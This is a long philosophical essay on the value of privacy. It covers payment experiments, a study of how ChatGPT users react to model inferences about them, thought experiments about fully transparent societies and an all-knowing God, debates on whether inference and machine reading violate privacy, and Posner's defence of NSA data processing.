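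*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which the costs of a data leak were fairly easy to calculate. On average, participants were willing to pay more than those costs for a label guaranteeing that no leak would occur. This could be because they valued privacy itself, or because they wanted certainty, since people often pay extra to remove a risk completely.

People may also resent others making money from them. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment at Cornell University in which 1,188 people took a personality test and then decided whether to sell their scores, with their names attached, to anonymous participants. With a single recipient, 21 per cent refused every price offered, up to $2.99. The share was 29 per cent with thirty recipients, and about 40 per cent with a single recipient who could resell the scores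 for a profit.

These people evidently minded something besides how many strangers would know about them. Fear of an unscrupulous buyer doesn't seem to explain it, since many still refused when the buyer was another participant. They may have thought it unfair for someone else to profit from their personalities. Comparing the options probably influenced them too. Everyone made four such choices, and in their first, when they had nothing to compare, there was no detectable difference between responses to thirty recipients and responses to one who could sell the information.

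Lin's "intrinsic" preference includes people's wish for dignity and autonomy, so it is not the same as a desire for privacy for its own sake. A man who hides his salary from his friends so that they keep treating him as an equal would have a positive *c*, even though he wants privacy as a means to friendship. A positive *c* is evidence against Posner's assumption if that assumption covers only material advantage, but we should expect it if the wide instrumental view is true.

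### Eighteen people read about themselves

People may feel differently about facts they never stated. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked eighteen regular ChatGPT users to upload their conversation histories to a research tool, which used a language model to draw conclusions about them, such as that one woman might be socially isolated. Participants each judged about twelve conclusions, 215 in all. They chose half of these, and the tool chose others that it rated as particularly sensitive.

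Participants were more curious than distressed. On five-point scales, they rated their interest at 4.33 on average, their upset at 1.67 and their fear at 1.72. Their average comfort with the conclusions was about 4, but fourteen of the eighteen were uncomfortable with at least one. Conclusions that seemed both intrusive and surprising scored 1.74 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for those that seemed intrusive but unsurprising. Part of the shock was finding out how much they had given away, which fits Roessler's point that people rely on their expectations about what others know.

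The participants' curiosity is weak evidence that people don't mind being known, because they were reading about themselves and the researchers saw only the conclusions that participants chose to share. Many people enjoy rereading their own diaries but would hate for a stranger to read them.

Participants' answers about who else might use the conclusions are more relevant. Their average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot's provider used them to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used them to choose advertisements, and 2.34 if third-party tools used them to act on the person's behalf. The facts were the same in each case, so these ratings support Nissenbaum's claim that the recipient and the terms of sharing matter. Some participants felt they had made a bargain only with the provider, an objection that doesn't depend on misuse. Others expected advertisers to exploit their weaknesses,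 such as a health condition. Monteiro and colleagues always paired each recipient with one particular use, so we can't tell from the ratings whether participants disliked the recipient or what it would do.

The participants were also few, fairly young and unusually familiar with AI. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82 per cent of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, though many had discussed their health or finances with ChatGPT. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) estimates that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their chats, but only $2.97 to keep the chats out of a model's training data. That could be because they would be embarrassed if a person read their chats, or because that person might be their employer.

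### Wanting privacy and having reason to want it

If a better experiment removed every fear and people still refused to disclose things, we would know that they wanted privacy for its own sake, but not that it had final value. A hotel guest may pay $10 extra to avoid room 13, although he knows that nothing would happen to him there. His preference serves no further purpose, yet hardly anyone would conclude that sleeping in another room is good for its own sake. The taste for privacy might similarly be a habit left over from guarding against real dangers.

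John Stuart Mill thought that the only evidence we can have that something is desirable is that people desire it. If he was right, a widespread desire for privacy is some evidence that privacy is desirable. But the guest's desire seems to be very weak evidence, presumably because he can't give a reason for it that survives a moment's thought. People who object to being watched can give reasons, such as respect or control over their own lives. We have to argue about whether those reasons are good, because an experiment that measures *c* more accurately can't settle it.

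The experiments bear more directly on the preference theory of harm, which holds that an undiscovered voyeur harms only people who wanted privacy for more than safety. Lin's results suggest that many people, but not all, want some facts kept private for more than safety. A clerk who secretly looked up two people's incomes might then harm only the one who had such a wish about income.

A low price also doesn't show that a right is unimportant. The $0.14 for gender is the average price for disclosing one fact once, and that fact is usually visible to anyone in the street. Prices also depend on how much people need the money, so a poor man may sell for a dollar what a rich man would not sell for fifty. Many citizens would probably sell their votes for $20 if it were legal, but a government that took their votes and gave them $20 each would still wrong them. Similarly, a woman who would gladly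 have sold a company her postcode for a dollar can complain if the company takes it without asking.

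## Whether a world of complete and harmless transparency would be acceptable

An experimenter can offer a woman a dollar for her postcode, but can't open everyone's life to everyone else and wait to see whether they miss anything. We have to imagine it, and what we conclude depends heavily on the details. Take Lena, who used to drink too much, owes her brother money, finds her best friend's husband dull, and keeps a drawer full of bad poems. There are at least four ways to make her life transparent:

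- Version A: an official called the registrar secretly knows all this, and everything about everyone else, and never does anything with it.
- Version B: the registrar knows the same things and never uses them, but everyone is aware that she knows.
- Version C: anyone can find out anything about anyone, and people are otherwise as they are now.
- Version D: anyone can find out anything about anyone, but nobody punishes, mocks or exploits anyone for it.

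Version A is perfect voyeurism on a national scale, so the arguments about the motel owner apply to it. In version B the registrar no longer deceives anyone, but people may start avoiding things they think she would dislike. If the narrow argument is sound, people in version D lose nothing of value by losing their privacy. Nobody misuses anything in B or D, so comparing them can help show what else Lena might object to. If she would mind B but not D, she probably objects to one person knowing everybody's business while nobody knows hers. If she would mind D but not B, she is probably bothered that her brother, her boss and her friend's husband can all look.

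"Everything" may or may not include thoughts. Cameras and bank records could reveal the poems and the debt, but they might not reveal what Lena thinks of her friend's husband if she has never told anyone. Most people who write about transparent societies have cameras and records in mind, while those who write about an all-knowing God have to include thoughts.

### The case for openness

The science-fiction writer David Brin gives the best-known argument for moving towards version C in *The Transparent Society*. If the police watch us with cameras, he thinks, we should be able to watch police stations, and if credit bureaus sell our data, we should know who buys it. He expects that governments, criminals and the rich would keep watching everyone else despite restrictions on surveillance, and that the restrictions would make it harder for everyone else to watch them. He also considers anonymity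 a historical anomaly, since our ancestors lived in close-knit villages.

Brin's *transparency page* adds that we can never be certain what powerful people know, but we can observe what they do and hold them to account. Brin therefore asks which matters more, what the government knows about us or what it might do to us. Anyone who accepts premise 1, that privacy matters only because of possible misuse, will choose the second. But Brin also wants to protect the forms of privacy he considers most important, so he is not recommending version C in full.

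In a later essay, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin writes that markets, science and democracy flourish "in direct proportion" to how much the people involved know. This is an exaggeration. Elections work better when nobody can find out how anyone else voted, because vote buyers then can't check whether people voted as they were paid to. Some scientific journals hide authors' names from referees so that the referees judge the work and not the person. But Brin is surely right that voters who can't see what their government does are likely to choose badly.

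Brin was replying to *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), in which the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects what he calls the mutual disclosure argument, that if I know your secrets, you can't use mine as a weapon against me. The argument is right about blackmail. In version C, nobody could make Lena pay to keep her past drinking quiet, because everyone could already find out about it. But people can persecute someone without threatening to reveal anything. A gay man in a hostile town gets no protection from knowing that his neighbours are straight. Similarly, Lena's boss can sack her for having been a drinker, but she can't sack him if he was one too.

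Some feminists have distrusted privacy for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catharine MacKinnon argued that privacy can be dangerous for women because it covers up violence at home and encourages the state not to intervene. Privacy has certainly hidden abusive men, but neighbours and police may know that a man beats his wife and still decide that it is a family matter. Transparency alone would not help her, because her husband is relying on their belief that it is not their business.

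In a 1988 reply to MacKinnon, Anita Allen agreed that people can use privacy to shield abuse, but thought it unacceptable to reject privacy completely for that reason, since the state could then scrutinise and intrude on everything that happens at home. Victims also need privacy. A woman who escapes to a refuge needs her husband not to know where it is, and in version C he could look up the address. Allen and others think that societies can redraw the line between private and public so that the state takes domestic violence seriously without intruding on the most intimate parts of women's lives. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep a good deal of privacy for the sake of the people MacKinnon wanted to protect.

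Brin and MacKinnon both want people to act on what they see, which conflicts with version D if D rules out all punishment. On that reading, a violent husband would be safer than he is now, because nobody would arrest him even though everyone could watch him. So we should take D to exclude only the misuse of information. The police could then stop the husband, and voters could remove a corrupt mayor, but nobody would sack Lena for having once drunk too much. Somebody would still have to decide which reactions count as misuse.

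### Friends who know what everyone knows

Charles Fried compared privacy to a source of capital that people spend in friendship and love. If Lena tells only her best friend about her drinking, she gives her friend something other people don't have. In version D, she has nothing like this to give.

James Rachels claimed more broadly that people need to control who has access to them and to information about them in order to have different kinds of relationships with different people. These relationships differ partly in how people behave. Lena and her best friend insult each other all evening and enjoy it, but Lena would never speak like that to the recently widowed man next door. If he could always listen, she would have to shock him or tone down the insults.

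Francesca Malloggi (2017) discusses Robert Gerstein's related idea that people in an intimate relationship take part in it without observing it. That can change when they become aware that someone is watching and judging them. If a couple realise during a quarrel that the neighbours can hear them, they begin to notice how they sound, whether or not the neighbours are unkind.

Privacy International's *Why privacy is for everyone* goes further and argues that if everyone knew everything about everybody, relationships could not vary in quality and real intimacy would be impossible. This is too strong. In *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood*, Jeffrey Reiman objected that intimacy consists in caring about someone, not in exchanging information. People tell a psychoanalyst things they might hesitate to tell a friend, but that doesn't make the relationship intimate. Caring doesn't seem to require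 secrets either. If Lena fell seriously ill in version D, the whole town could know within an hour, but only a few people would sit up with her at night.

People can also open up to someone who already knows. In *Privacy and Control*, the philosopher Scott Davison (1997) observes that parents who have discovered what a child did often ask about it anyway, to give the child a chance to own up. This can work even if the child knows that the parents know. So in version D Lena could still tell her brother that she is ashamed of not having paid him back, although he could have looked it up. But owning up differs from confiding a secret, which offers honesty and also lets a friend know that she is one of the few people to hear it.

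Attention might partly replace secrets in marking out friends. Everyone in version D can look at everyone, but nobody has time to look at many people, so Lena's friends might be those who bother to keep up with her. But the onlookers would then do the choosing. A stranger who admired her poems could read every draft and know her better than her best friend does, whether or not she wanted him to. She could prevent a friendship by refusing to talk to him, but she would have less say than she has now over how close he gets.

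### Tact and the freedom to be bad

Most people's social lives mainly involve people who aren't their friends. In *Concealment and Exposure*, Thomas Nagel (2002) thinks that these dealings depend on conventions of reticence, because people's inner lives are unruly and public space is limited. He considers naked exposure "disqualifying" whether or not anyone disapproves of what they see. Suppose Lena chairs a committee that includes her best friend's husband. They can discuss the budget while she keeps her opinion of him to herself. If he and the rest of the committee could see what she thinks of him, they would probably have to put off discussing the budget, even if everyone were kind about it.

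Brin has speculated that if everyone could watch everyone, new patterns of tact would probably develop. This is partly plausible, because complete transparency would extend to the act of looking, so anyone who read about their neighbours would have to accept that the neighbours could find out. People also seem to mind exposure less when it is mutual. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, for example, Posner lists locker rooms and nudist colonies as exceptions to the nudity taboo.

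But if tact means that people mostly don't look, then on an access account they have regained much of their privacy, which manners now protect instead of walls. Version D might be quite pleasant for that reason, but that wouldn't show that its people could do without privacy.

A less respectable use of privacy is to get away with things. In *Privacy and the Importance of 'Getting Away With It'*, Cressida Gaukroger (2020) argues that privacy protects the "freedom to be bad", meaning the freedom to do or think things that would warrant blame or punishment if they became public, and that this is good. People would seem to have more of this freedom in version D than they have now, since nobody would mock them, or punish them for anything minor.

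Suppose, however, that Lena's brother is slowly dying. One night, worn out from nursing him, she writes a page saying that she wishes he would hurry up. As things are, she can burn the page and be a better nurse in the morning. In version D nobody would punish her, but her brother could read the page, so she would have to either leave it unwritten or risk hurting him. Gaukroger's freedom can't be unlimited, since the violent husband wants it too. It seems most valuable where the bad thing is a thought or does no damage unless someone else finds out.

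### Effects of openness, or parts of what privacy is

None of these losses requires anybody to misuse information, so premise 1 is false if even one of them is real. If openness merely causes the losses, the people in version D might find another way to get what they lost, and the wide instrumental view would describe their situation correctly. But if privacy is part of what they lost, they cannot get it back without privacy.

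Privacy seems to matter for Lena's page about her brother only because of its effects. She wants some relief and doesn't want to hurt him. If he never looked, or understood exhaustion well enough not to mind, she would have lost nothing. The committee would also lose nothing if its members learned to hear what people think of them and carry on with the budget. Nagel would probably doubt that people can do this, but his doubt is about human psychology.

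Confiding, by contrast, would be impossible in version D however kind or practised people became, because to confide in a friend is to tell her something one doesn't tell everybody. But this isn't enough to support privacy, since nobody in a country without locks is worse off for being unable to pick one. We also need a reason to think that confiding is worth something apart from the closeness it leads to, which Reiman thinks people can have in other ways.

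One reason is that people sometimes value keeping something to themselves even when they have nothing to hide. Suppose a couple learn they are expecting a child and decide to tell nobody for a week. They aren't afraid of anyone's reaction and will be delighted to tell their families on Sunday. In version D they could be just as happy about the child, but they could not have that week. Part of what they enjoy about it is that nobody else knows, so privacy is part of what they value rather than a means to it. This good is probably modest, but it seems real. People raised in version D wouldn't miss it, but people can lack something good without missing it, as someone born without a sense of smell may.

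The loss would be much larger under Lowry Pressly's theory. The Tangent Space's *What is privacy and why is it good?* summarises his view that privacy protects what he calls "oblivion", as well as people's safety from the use of information. If oblivion requires that some facts about us remain unknown, people in version D could have none. The example of the couple is easier to accept, because we don't need a theory to see what they would lose.

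### A watcher who is perfectly good

Philosophers of religion have long discussed something very close to version B. Douglas Lackey published *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* in 1984, and others have since argued about whether a God who knows everything about everyone violates their privacy. Most of them also understand God to be perfectly good, so believers think they live under a watcher who knows even their thoughts and will never misuse them.

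In Stephen Davis's dialogue *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or That God Exist)* (2014), a philosopher named William says he would rather there were no God, partly because he wants his privacy. His colleague Jill finds this absurd. She points out that God won't publish anyone's social security number, and that people who molest children count on privacy. William accepts that God would be good but still finds it "creepy and invasive" for God to know everything about him. Jill finds it comforting, and they agree to move on. People often disagree about version B in the same way once they have set misuse aside.

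Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, use God to argue that nobody has such a right:

1. If people had a right that others not acquire certain information about them, an all-knowing being would violate it constantly.
2. A morally perfect being violates nobody's rights.
3. Nobody thinks that being all-knowing prevents God from being morally perfect.
4. So people have no such right.

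They explain this by distinguishing actions from things that happen to us. If you turn a corner and see someone lying naked in the street, you can't help learning what he looks like. But you may do wrong if you stay to stare, because staring is an action. They think rights can apply to how people find things out and to what they do afterwards, but not to the learning itself. God uses only acceptable means and puts what he knows to the best use. They add that mind-readers who could learn everything about us from a passing glance would not violate our rights over our bodies or property.

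The distinction is sound, but it undermines privacy less than Persson and Savulescu suggest. If a mind-reader can choose whether to look into Lena's eyes, looking is an action, and she may have a right that he not do it. Persson and Savulescu do not say what makes a means of finding out unacceptable. One answer is that it is unacceptable to set out to learn what someone reasonably wants to keep to herself. On Davison's similar definition, someone violates your privacy by deliberately learning something private about you without your consent, but not by finding a page from your personnel file that somebody left on his desk by mistake.

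Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, objects to the argument itself. If conceiving of God were enough to refute a right, no right would survive, since for any right we can describe a being that conflicts with it. He adds that people may lose privacy only to other people, just as one might think a dog in the bedroom doesn't reduce anyone's privacy. Even if God does reduce our privacy, God may do no wrong. God is not at fault if he can't help knowing everything, and if he can, a good God would refrain from knowing whenever our rights required it. At most, then, other considerations sometimes override the right to privacy.

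*Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state* (2017) argues that God infringes people's privacy but has both an excuse and a justification, and that states can sometimes use the same defence. Extending the defence from God to states warrants caution, because no state can use it if it depends at all on God's being perfectly good.

For version D, a more useful question is whether people lose something even if nobody wrongs them. Guy Kahane raised this question about God in *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011). In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, he explains that if God exists, none of us can have full privacy, although God has done nothing blameworthy. God's existence could be worse for us in this respect and still much better overall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* says that the argument requires privacy to be intrinsically valuable, and that philosophers have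 done little to show that it is. But the argument could also succeed if privacy were a means to other goods that God's knowledge prevents.

Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain proposed several such goods in 1992, including intimacy, trust, and independent moral thought. They concluded that God chooses not to know some things about us. Davison doubts that this is possible for a being who sustains the whole world from moment to moment. He also points out that what people regard as private is itself revealing, so God would need to know a good deal about them to know what to avoid learning. Any well-meaning human watcher would have the same problem.

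Falls-Corbitt and McLain argued that people who think God observes their every thought can never learn that God has trusted them. Davison replies that trust requires giving up control but doesn't require ignorance of what will happen. He says he can trust his five-year-old nephew with a bowl of candy even if he knows the boy will eat it. This example is hard to believe, but his claim that we can trust someone we know will behave well is more convincing. In version D, people could show trust by choosing not to look, which an all-knowing God can't do. Since looking would be visible too, Lena could find out that her brother had never checked on her.

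Davison also rejects the idea that an all-knowing God would discourage independent thought, because people who believed in such a God have thought things that were unthinkable in their religion. He believes that knowing God is aware of our thoughts would make us feel more responsible for them, though he concedes it could make us feel overburdened.

The debate also bears on the difference between versions A and B. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Lougheed suggests that God may hide so that people can experience complete privacy, even if it is an illusion. This makes sense only if experiencing a good is as valuable as having it. Anyone who thinks the motel guests lost something will reject that assumption.

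Even if Jill is right to find God's knowledge comforting, we can infer little from this about version D. Davison remarks that God does not reveal the intimate details of our lives to other people, "thank goodness". A believer can be content for God to know about her worst night and still be horrified at the idea of her colleagues knowing, however kind they are, because she has to face them at work.

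### Who guarantees that nobody gets hurt

So far, we have stipulated that version D is harmless. If somebody proposed creating such a society, we would want to know what guaranteed its harmlessness. A powerful authority might stop people from mocking or exploiting each other. Everyone could watch this authority, as Brin would want, but they would also need the power to stop any officials who began persecuting people. Without that power, the authority would dominate everyone, however well it behaved. Alternatively, people might be too decent to misuse what they know. The guarantee would then depend on their character, and eventually on their children's.

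Decent people also react to what they learn. Suppose Lena is getting to like a man called Erik, looks up his past, and finds that he left two earlier partners when they fell ill. She decides not to see him again. She hasn't punished, mocked or exploited him, and Posner would say she has sensibly avoided a bad bargain. But Erik is worse off because she could look. Protecting him would mean stopping people from choosing their company based on what they know, which would be a far greater loss than most kinds of surveillance cause. So even if nobody in version D misuses information, there will still be disappointment, and some people will still have good reasons to want to hide things.

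The guarantee of harmlessness also has to last. *Personal Health Surveillance*, a paper on monitoring people's health with mobile technology, argues that even a well-intentioned surveillance programme supported by a democratic majority has significant potential for abuse. *Fear of panoptic surveillance* describes an online argument over the Israeli government's use of phone tracking against COVID-19. Some commenters predicted that the tracking would continue after it was no longer needed, because a government used to such powers will not give them up. That fear isn't foolish, though the comments don't show what the government went on to do.

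A small yearly risk becomes large over decades. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a government willing to persecute people comes to power. The chance that this happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent over ten years, just under 40 per cent over fifty and 63 per cent over a hundred. The 1 per cent is invented, and real risks change from year to year. But if Lena is thirty, facts about her religion or her health could matter for another fifty years, and today's government can't bind whoever inherits the records.

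Deleting old records would help. If the country kept only the last five years of records, a bad government would be just as likely to come to power, but it would inherit much less information. However, a country that deletes records stops people from finding some things out, so it is no longer completely transparent. It would be protecting people by giving them some privacy.

None of this counts against premise 1, which we can test only by supposing that the guarantee is perfect. People in such a world would be so unlike us that it is hard to know how far to trust our discomfort at the thought of living there. The couple who keep their news to themselves for a week are better evidence, because they were never afraid of anyone.

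### What each account implies

The table assumes that the registrar in versions A and B could misuse what she knows, and that nobody has agreed to be watched. An access account measures only how much privacy people have, so its row doesn't settle whether they should mind losing it.

| | A: one party secretly knows | B: one party openly knows | C: everyone can know, people as they are | D: everyone can know, no misuse |
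|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow instrumental view | Acceptable if she is certain never to misuse it | Acceptable on the same condition, though people may worry needlessly | Bad, because people will misuse what they learn | Acceptable if the guarantee holds |
| Wide instrumental view | Little lost while it stays secret | Some loss, because people hold back | Bad, for misuse and for the loss of other goods | Some loss, such as room to be tactless or bad without hurting anyone |
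| Dignity and respect | Wrong, because she hides an audience from people who would object | Benn's argument no longer applies, but Bloustein's does | Wrong when people look against someone's wishes | The same as C, unless people show respect by not looking |
| Access account | Privacy completely lost | Privacy completely lost | Lost wherever people look | Lost wherever people look |
| Control account | Control lost without people's knowledge | Control lost, and people know it | Control lost to everyone | Control lost to everyone, however kind they are |
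| Contextual integrity | Breaks present norms | Breaks present norms, unless they change | Breaks present norms and damages settings such as health care | Breaks our norms, but perhaps not those of the people who live there |
| Republican view | Domination by the registrar | Domination by the registrar | Less one-sided, but the powerful can still dominate the weak | Objectionable if misuse is possible, but not if it is impossible |

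## Whether inference or reading by a machine can violate privacy

Lena's neighbours could find out that she used to drink too much by looking up her records. They might also guess it from things she lets everyone see, if she only orders soda water and leaves parties early. Or a computer might go through all her records without any neighbour reading them. It isn't obvious that the guess or the computer's search violates Lena's privacy, because a neighbour who guesses hasn't looked at anything she keeps private, and the computer may not count as somebody who knows her secret.

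### Drawing conclusions from what one may know

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends what he calls the Inference Principle. It holds that someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything she likes from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his cases, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home, and sends him pictures. Smith doesn't realise that this reveals anything about his kidneys, which he would rather Tom didn't know about. But Tom can hardly miss it:

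1. Smith is on dialysis.
2. People on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys.
3. So Smith has dysfunctional kidneys.

Tom learned the first fact from Smith and the second from a textbook, and Mainz thinks Tom does nothing wrong by putting them together. Mainz says the same about Tim, a data scientist whose neighbour Jones has told him at length about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones, who wanted to keep his politics to himself, probably does too.

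Mainz argues that if every step towards a conclusion is legitimate, it is hard to see how reaching the conclusion could be illegitimate. He compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of justice, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. He also follows Thomson, who thought you can violate someone's right to privacy by looking or listening, but not by simply knowing something.

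The principle doesn't justify inferences from stolen data, and it doesn't imply that Tim may tell the whole street how Jones votes. Mainz suggests that Tom might have obtained the information by deception if he had asked about the dialysis because he knew what Smith didn't.

Mainz's main opponents are Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who think people give up their right to privacy only over what they mean to make public. In their example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realising that experts can tell from it that she has a rare disorder. A researcher, Brian, works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think Brian violates her right just by working it out. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would also infringe it if he met Annabel at a party and deduced her condition from her stories.

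Mainz finds this hard to believe, because if Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion about Jones, he would have to look away when Jones drove home, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about the truck. This is a good objection to a duty not to notice things, but Brian did more than notice something. Suppose he had told nobody, but had spent a weekend going through Annabel's DNA to find out what was wrong with her. People can refrain from that kind of search without having to look away or cover their ears.

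The argument from legitimate steps also assumes that inferring is a legitimate step, which Rumbold and Wilson deny. Suppose a woman gives a colleague a holiday photograph, and he has a program that can infer from it exactly what she looks like undressed. He obtained both legitimately, so the Inference Principle implies that he can run the program without violating her right to privacy. Yet he sees what a voyeur at her window would have seen. Mainz could say that the colleague wrongs her in some way unrelated to privacy, but then it is unclear why we shouldn't say the same about the voyeur.

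The scope of Mainz's principle also depends on what "legitimately" covers. A customer may let her phone company store records of her calls so that it can write her monthly bill. According to Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, this doesn't mean she permits any other analysis. If people hand over information for particular purposes, many of the inferences companies draw from it may fall outside the principle.

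### Ninety-five shoppers out of a hundred

Tom's conclusion had to be true if his premises were, but most of what companies infer about people is only probable. Suppose 95 of every 100 people with a certain shopping pattern have diabetes, and a clerk sees that Ruth's shopping fits the pattern. If he has nothing else to go on, he should be 95 per cent confident that she has diabetes. But many philosophers would deny that he knows it, even if he happens to be right, because he would have believed the same about each of the five who don't have it. Similarly, someone who holds one of a hundred lottery tickets can be 99 per cent confident that she will lose, but she doesn't know it until the draw.

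Philosophers call the clerk's evidence statistical, or "naked" if he has only the figures. If he had looked in Ruth's handbag and found a prescription for insulin with her name on it, he would have had individualised evidence, which concerns Ruth in particular. The prescription probably wouldn't have been there if she had been healthy. Individualised evidence isn't necessarily more reliable than statistical evidence. If pharmacies mixed up enough prescriptions, the clerk might still be only 95 per cent confident after looking in the bag.

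In a 2021 paper, Munch asks whether this difference matters to privacy. If people violate privacy only by acquiring knowledge, or evidence good enough for outright belief, the clerk who relies on the shopping pattern hasn't violated anyone's privacy. Munch thinks we should instead ask why familiar violations are objectionable, and whether those reasons also apply to someone who learns only that something is very probable. They often do. An employer who doesn't want staff with diabetes will turn Ruth down if she is 95 per cent likely to have it. The woman who wanted to be just another alto would lose that if the choir were 95 per cent sure about her anorexia.

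Munch concludes that some statistical inferences can be as objectionable as using an X-ray device to look inside someone's safe. He suggests that people may have an interest in "credal privacy", which concerns how confident others are in their beliefs about them, not only what others fully believe. He doesn't say exactly which inferences violate privacy, because that depends on which theory of what makes them wrong is correct.

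Mainz replies that X-raying a safe is a wrongful way to get information, whereas the clerk got his information properly. This difference in behavior matters if snooping is wrong because it shows disrespect. But it matters little to Ruth if she mainly minds that the clerk can now tell. The two kinds of evidence are also less distinct than the example suggests. If Ruth buys glucose tablets because she has diabetes, her shopping is a trace of her illness, much as the prescription is.

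Munch has also argued that privacy rights could restrict what we believe, as well as how we get evidence. He admits that this requires people to have some direct control over their beliefs, which is controversial. A clerk who knows the figures and sees the basket can hardly avoid becoming confident. But the shop can decide not to run the calculation on its customers, so a rule against some inferences is easier for companies to follow than for individuals.

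### When the guess is wrong

Omar is one of the five shoppers who fit the pattern but don't have diabetes. On an access account, the clerk who thinks Omar has it has learned nothing about his health, so Omar seems to have lost no privacy. Mainz finds it strange to think that a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy, though he notes that followers of Prosser might disagree, since putting someone in a false light was one of Prosser's four wrongs. Munch is less sure. He points out that even when the evidence is misleading, an observer may have learned a true fact about probability, in this case that someone who shops like Omar is very likely to have diabetes.

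A false guess can also reduce Omar's privacy later. If his colleagues think he has diabetes and he wants to correct them, he has to discuss his health with them. And if the clerk was trying to find out about Omar, the attempt itself may have wronged Omar, as a peeping Tom wrongs a woman even if she is hiding under the bed and he can't see her. But if Omar loses a job because of the mistake, his main complaint is probably that the employer treated him unfairly on the basis of something untrue.

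Accuracy figures can hide how common such mistakes are. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a condition, and a program correctly flags 95 per cent of those who have it but also flags 5 per cent of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, we should expect these results:

| | Has the condition | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 people the program flags, or about 16 per cent, are ill. Someone who sees that it has flagged Ruth should raise his estimate of the chance that she is ill from 1 per cent to 16, so he has learned something about her, though not very much. A more accurate program would put fewer healthy people under suspicion, but it would also expose the ill more completely, because a larger share of the people it flagged would be ill.

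### What one person reveals about another

One person's disclosure can reveal private information about another. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz describe identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is prone to a heart disease, and posts the result online. Anyone who sees the post and knows that Peter has an identical twin can work out that Carl is prone to the disease too. Carl is furious. He had taken a similar test years earlier and told no one, because he knew that his result would also reveal Peter's.

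Munch and Mainz think Carl may have a valid claim but don't think it generalises. They argue that a right can't impose duties on people who have no way of telling what those duties require. Suppose Miles is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and mentions it to a friend, taking care to say nothing about his brother's health. The friend happens to have been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong with the brother. If Miles had a duty not to let others infer things about his brother, he would have breached it without any chance of knowing. Or he might keep quiet needlessly, when his friend wouldn't have worked anything out. Genetic tests are an exception because it is common knowledge that they reveal facts about relatives.

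The same uncertainty affects people who disclose things about themselves. A woman sends a friend a photograph from the beach. From it, the friend can tell that the woman has early skin cancer, and that she has probably quarrelled with her husband, since she isn't wearing her ring. If sending the photograph gave the friend permission to infer all this, the woman would have given away far more than she could have foreseen. Munch and Mainz therefore compare four possible sets of rules:

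| | Sharing a photograph permits others only to see it | Sharing it also permits every inference from it |
|---|---|---|
| **People may share facts about themselves even if these reveal facts about others** | Fair | Unfair to those who share |
| **People must not share facts that reveal facts about others** | Unfair to those with the duty | Unfair to everyone |

They choose the top left. This is in tension with the claim in Mainz's earlier paper that someone who waives her right over a fact also waives it over whatever others infer from that fact. Mainz can keep the Inference Principle if people have no right against such inferences, a possibility the joint paper leaves open.

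Social networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. Mainz discusses how Facebook can use what people share to make inferences about their friends who have never joined. He thinks these inferences needn't violate anyone's right to privacy, because we all guess at people's politics from who they spend time with. But he grants that Facebook may have acted wrongly earlier, by asking users to import their friends' contact details without the friends' consent.

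Munch and Mainz also allow for duties on those who exploit such connections, and for laws that treat the connections as a harmful side effect of sharing. Putting the burden there seems sensible. If a million people have already contributed to a model that predicts illness, one more person keeping her shopping private will protect almost nobody, but all of them could be protected by a rule about what the model's owner may do with it.

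### Posner's computer

In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the NSA to listen in on communications without court orders. That month, in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) defended the mass collection of personal data. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient (quoted in Daniel Solove's reply on TeachPrivacy). He added that computers protect privacy by sifting the data, which leaves intelligence officers much less to read. But he accepted that legal limits would apply once an officer wanted to examine a conversation the computer had picked out (quoted in Young 2006).

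Access accounts of privacy support Posner. Macnish thinks that the intelligence agencies didn't reduce anyone's privacy by storing data that no analyst opened, and the same reasoning applies to data that only a program has searched. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, reaches a similar conclusion but adds that the agency might still have violated people's right to privacy. The NSA's own terminology went further. According to Schneier's *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the agency didn't count data in its databases as "collected" until its computers had singled out a particular person.

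Solove objects that, on Posner's reasoning, the government could put cameras in everyone's home as long as only computers watched the footage. He also thinks Posner contradicts his own 2004 ruling that disclosing a patient's medical record would invade her privacy even if nobody could tell whose record it was. But the two positions are consistent if privacy depends on whether a person reads the record. The camera example is a better objection, though Posner would presumably reply that the cameras are frightening because officials could decide to watch.

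That reply concedes a good deal to republicans, who would point out that officials with a stored recording of everyone's home life have power over everyone, whether or not they ever watch it. The clerk with the keys has the same kind of power, and putting a computer in the room with her doesn't reduce it. But this is an objection to keeping the archive. A spam filter that reads a message, sorts it and keeps no copy gives nobody any new power, so it doesn't seem to dominate anyone.

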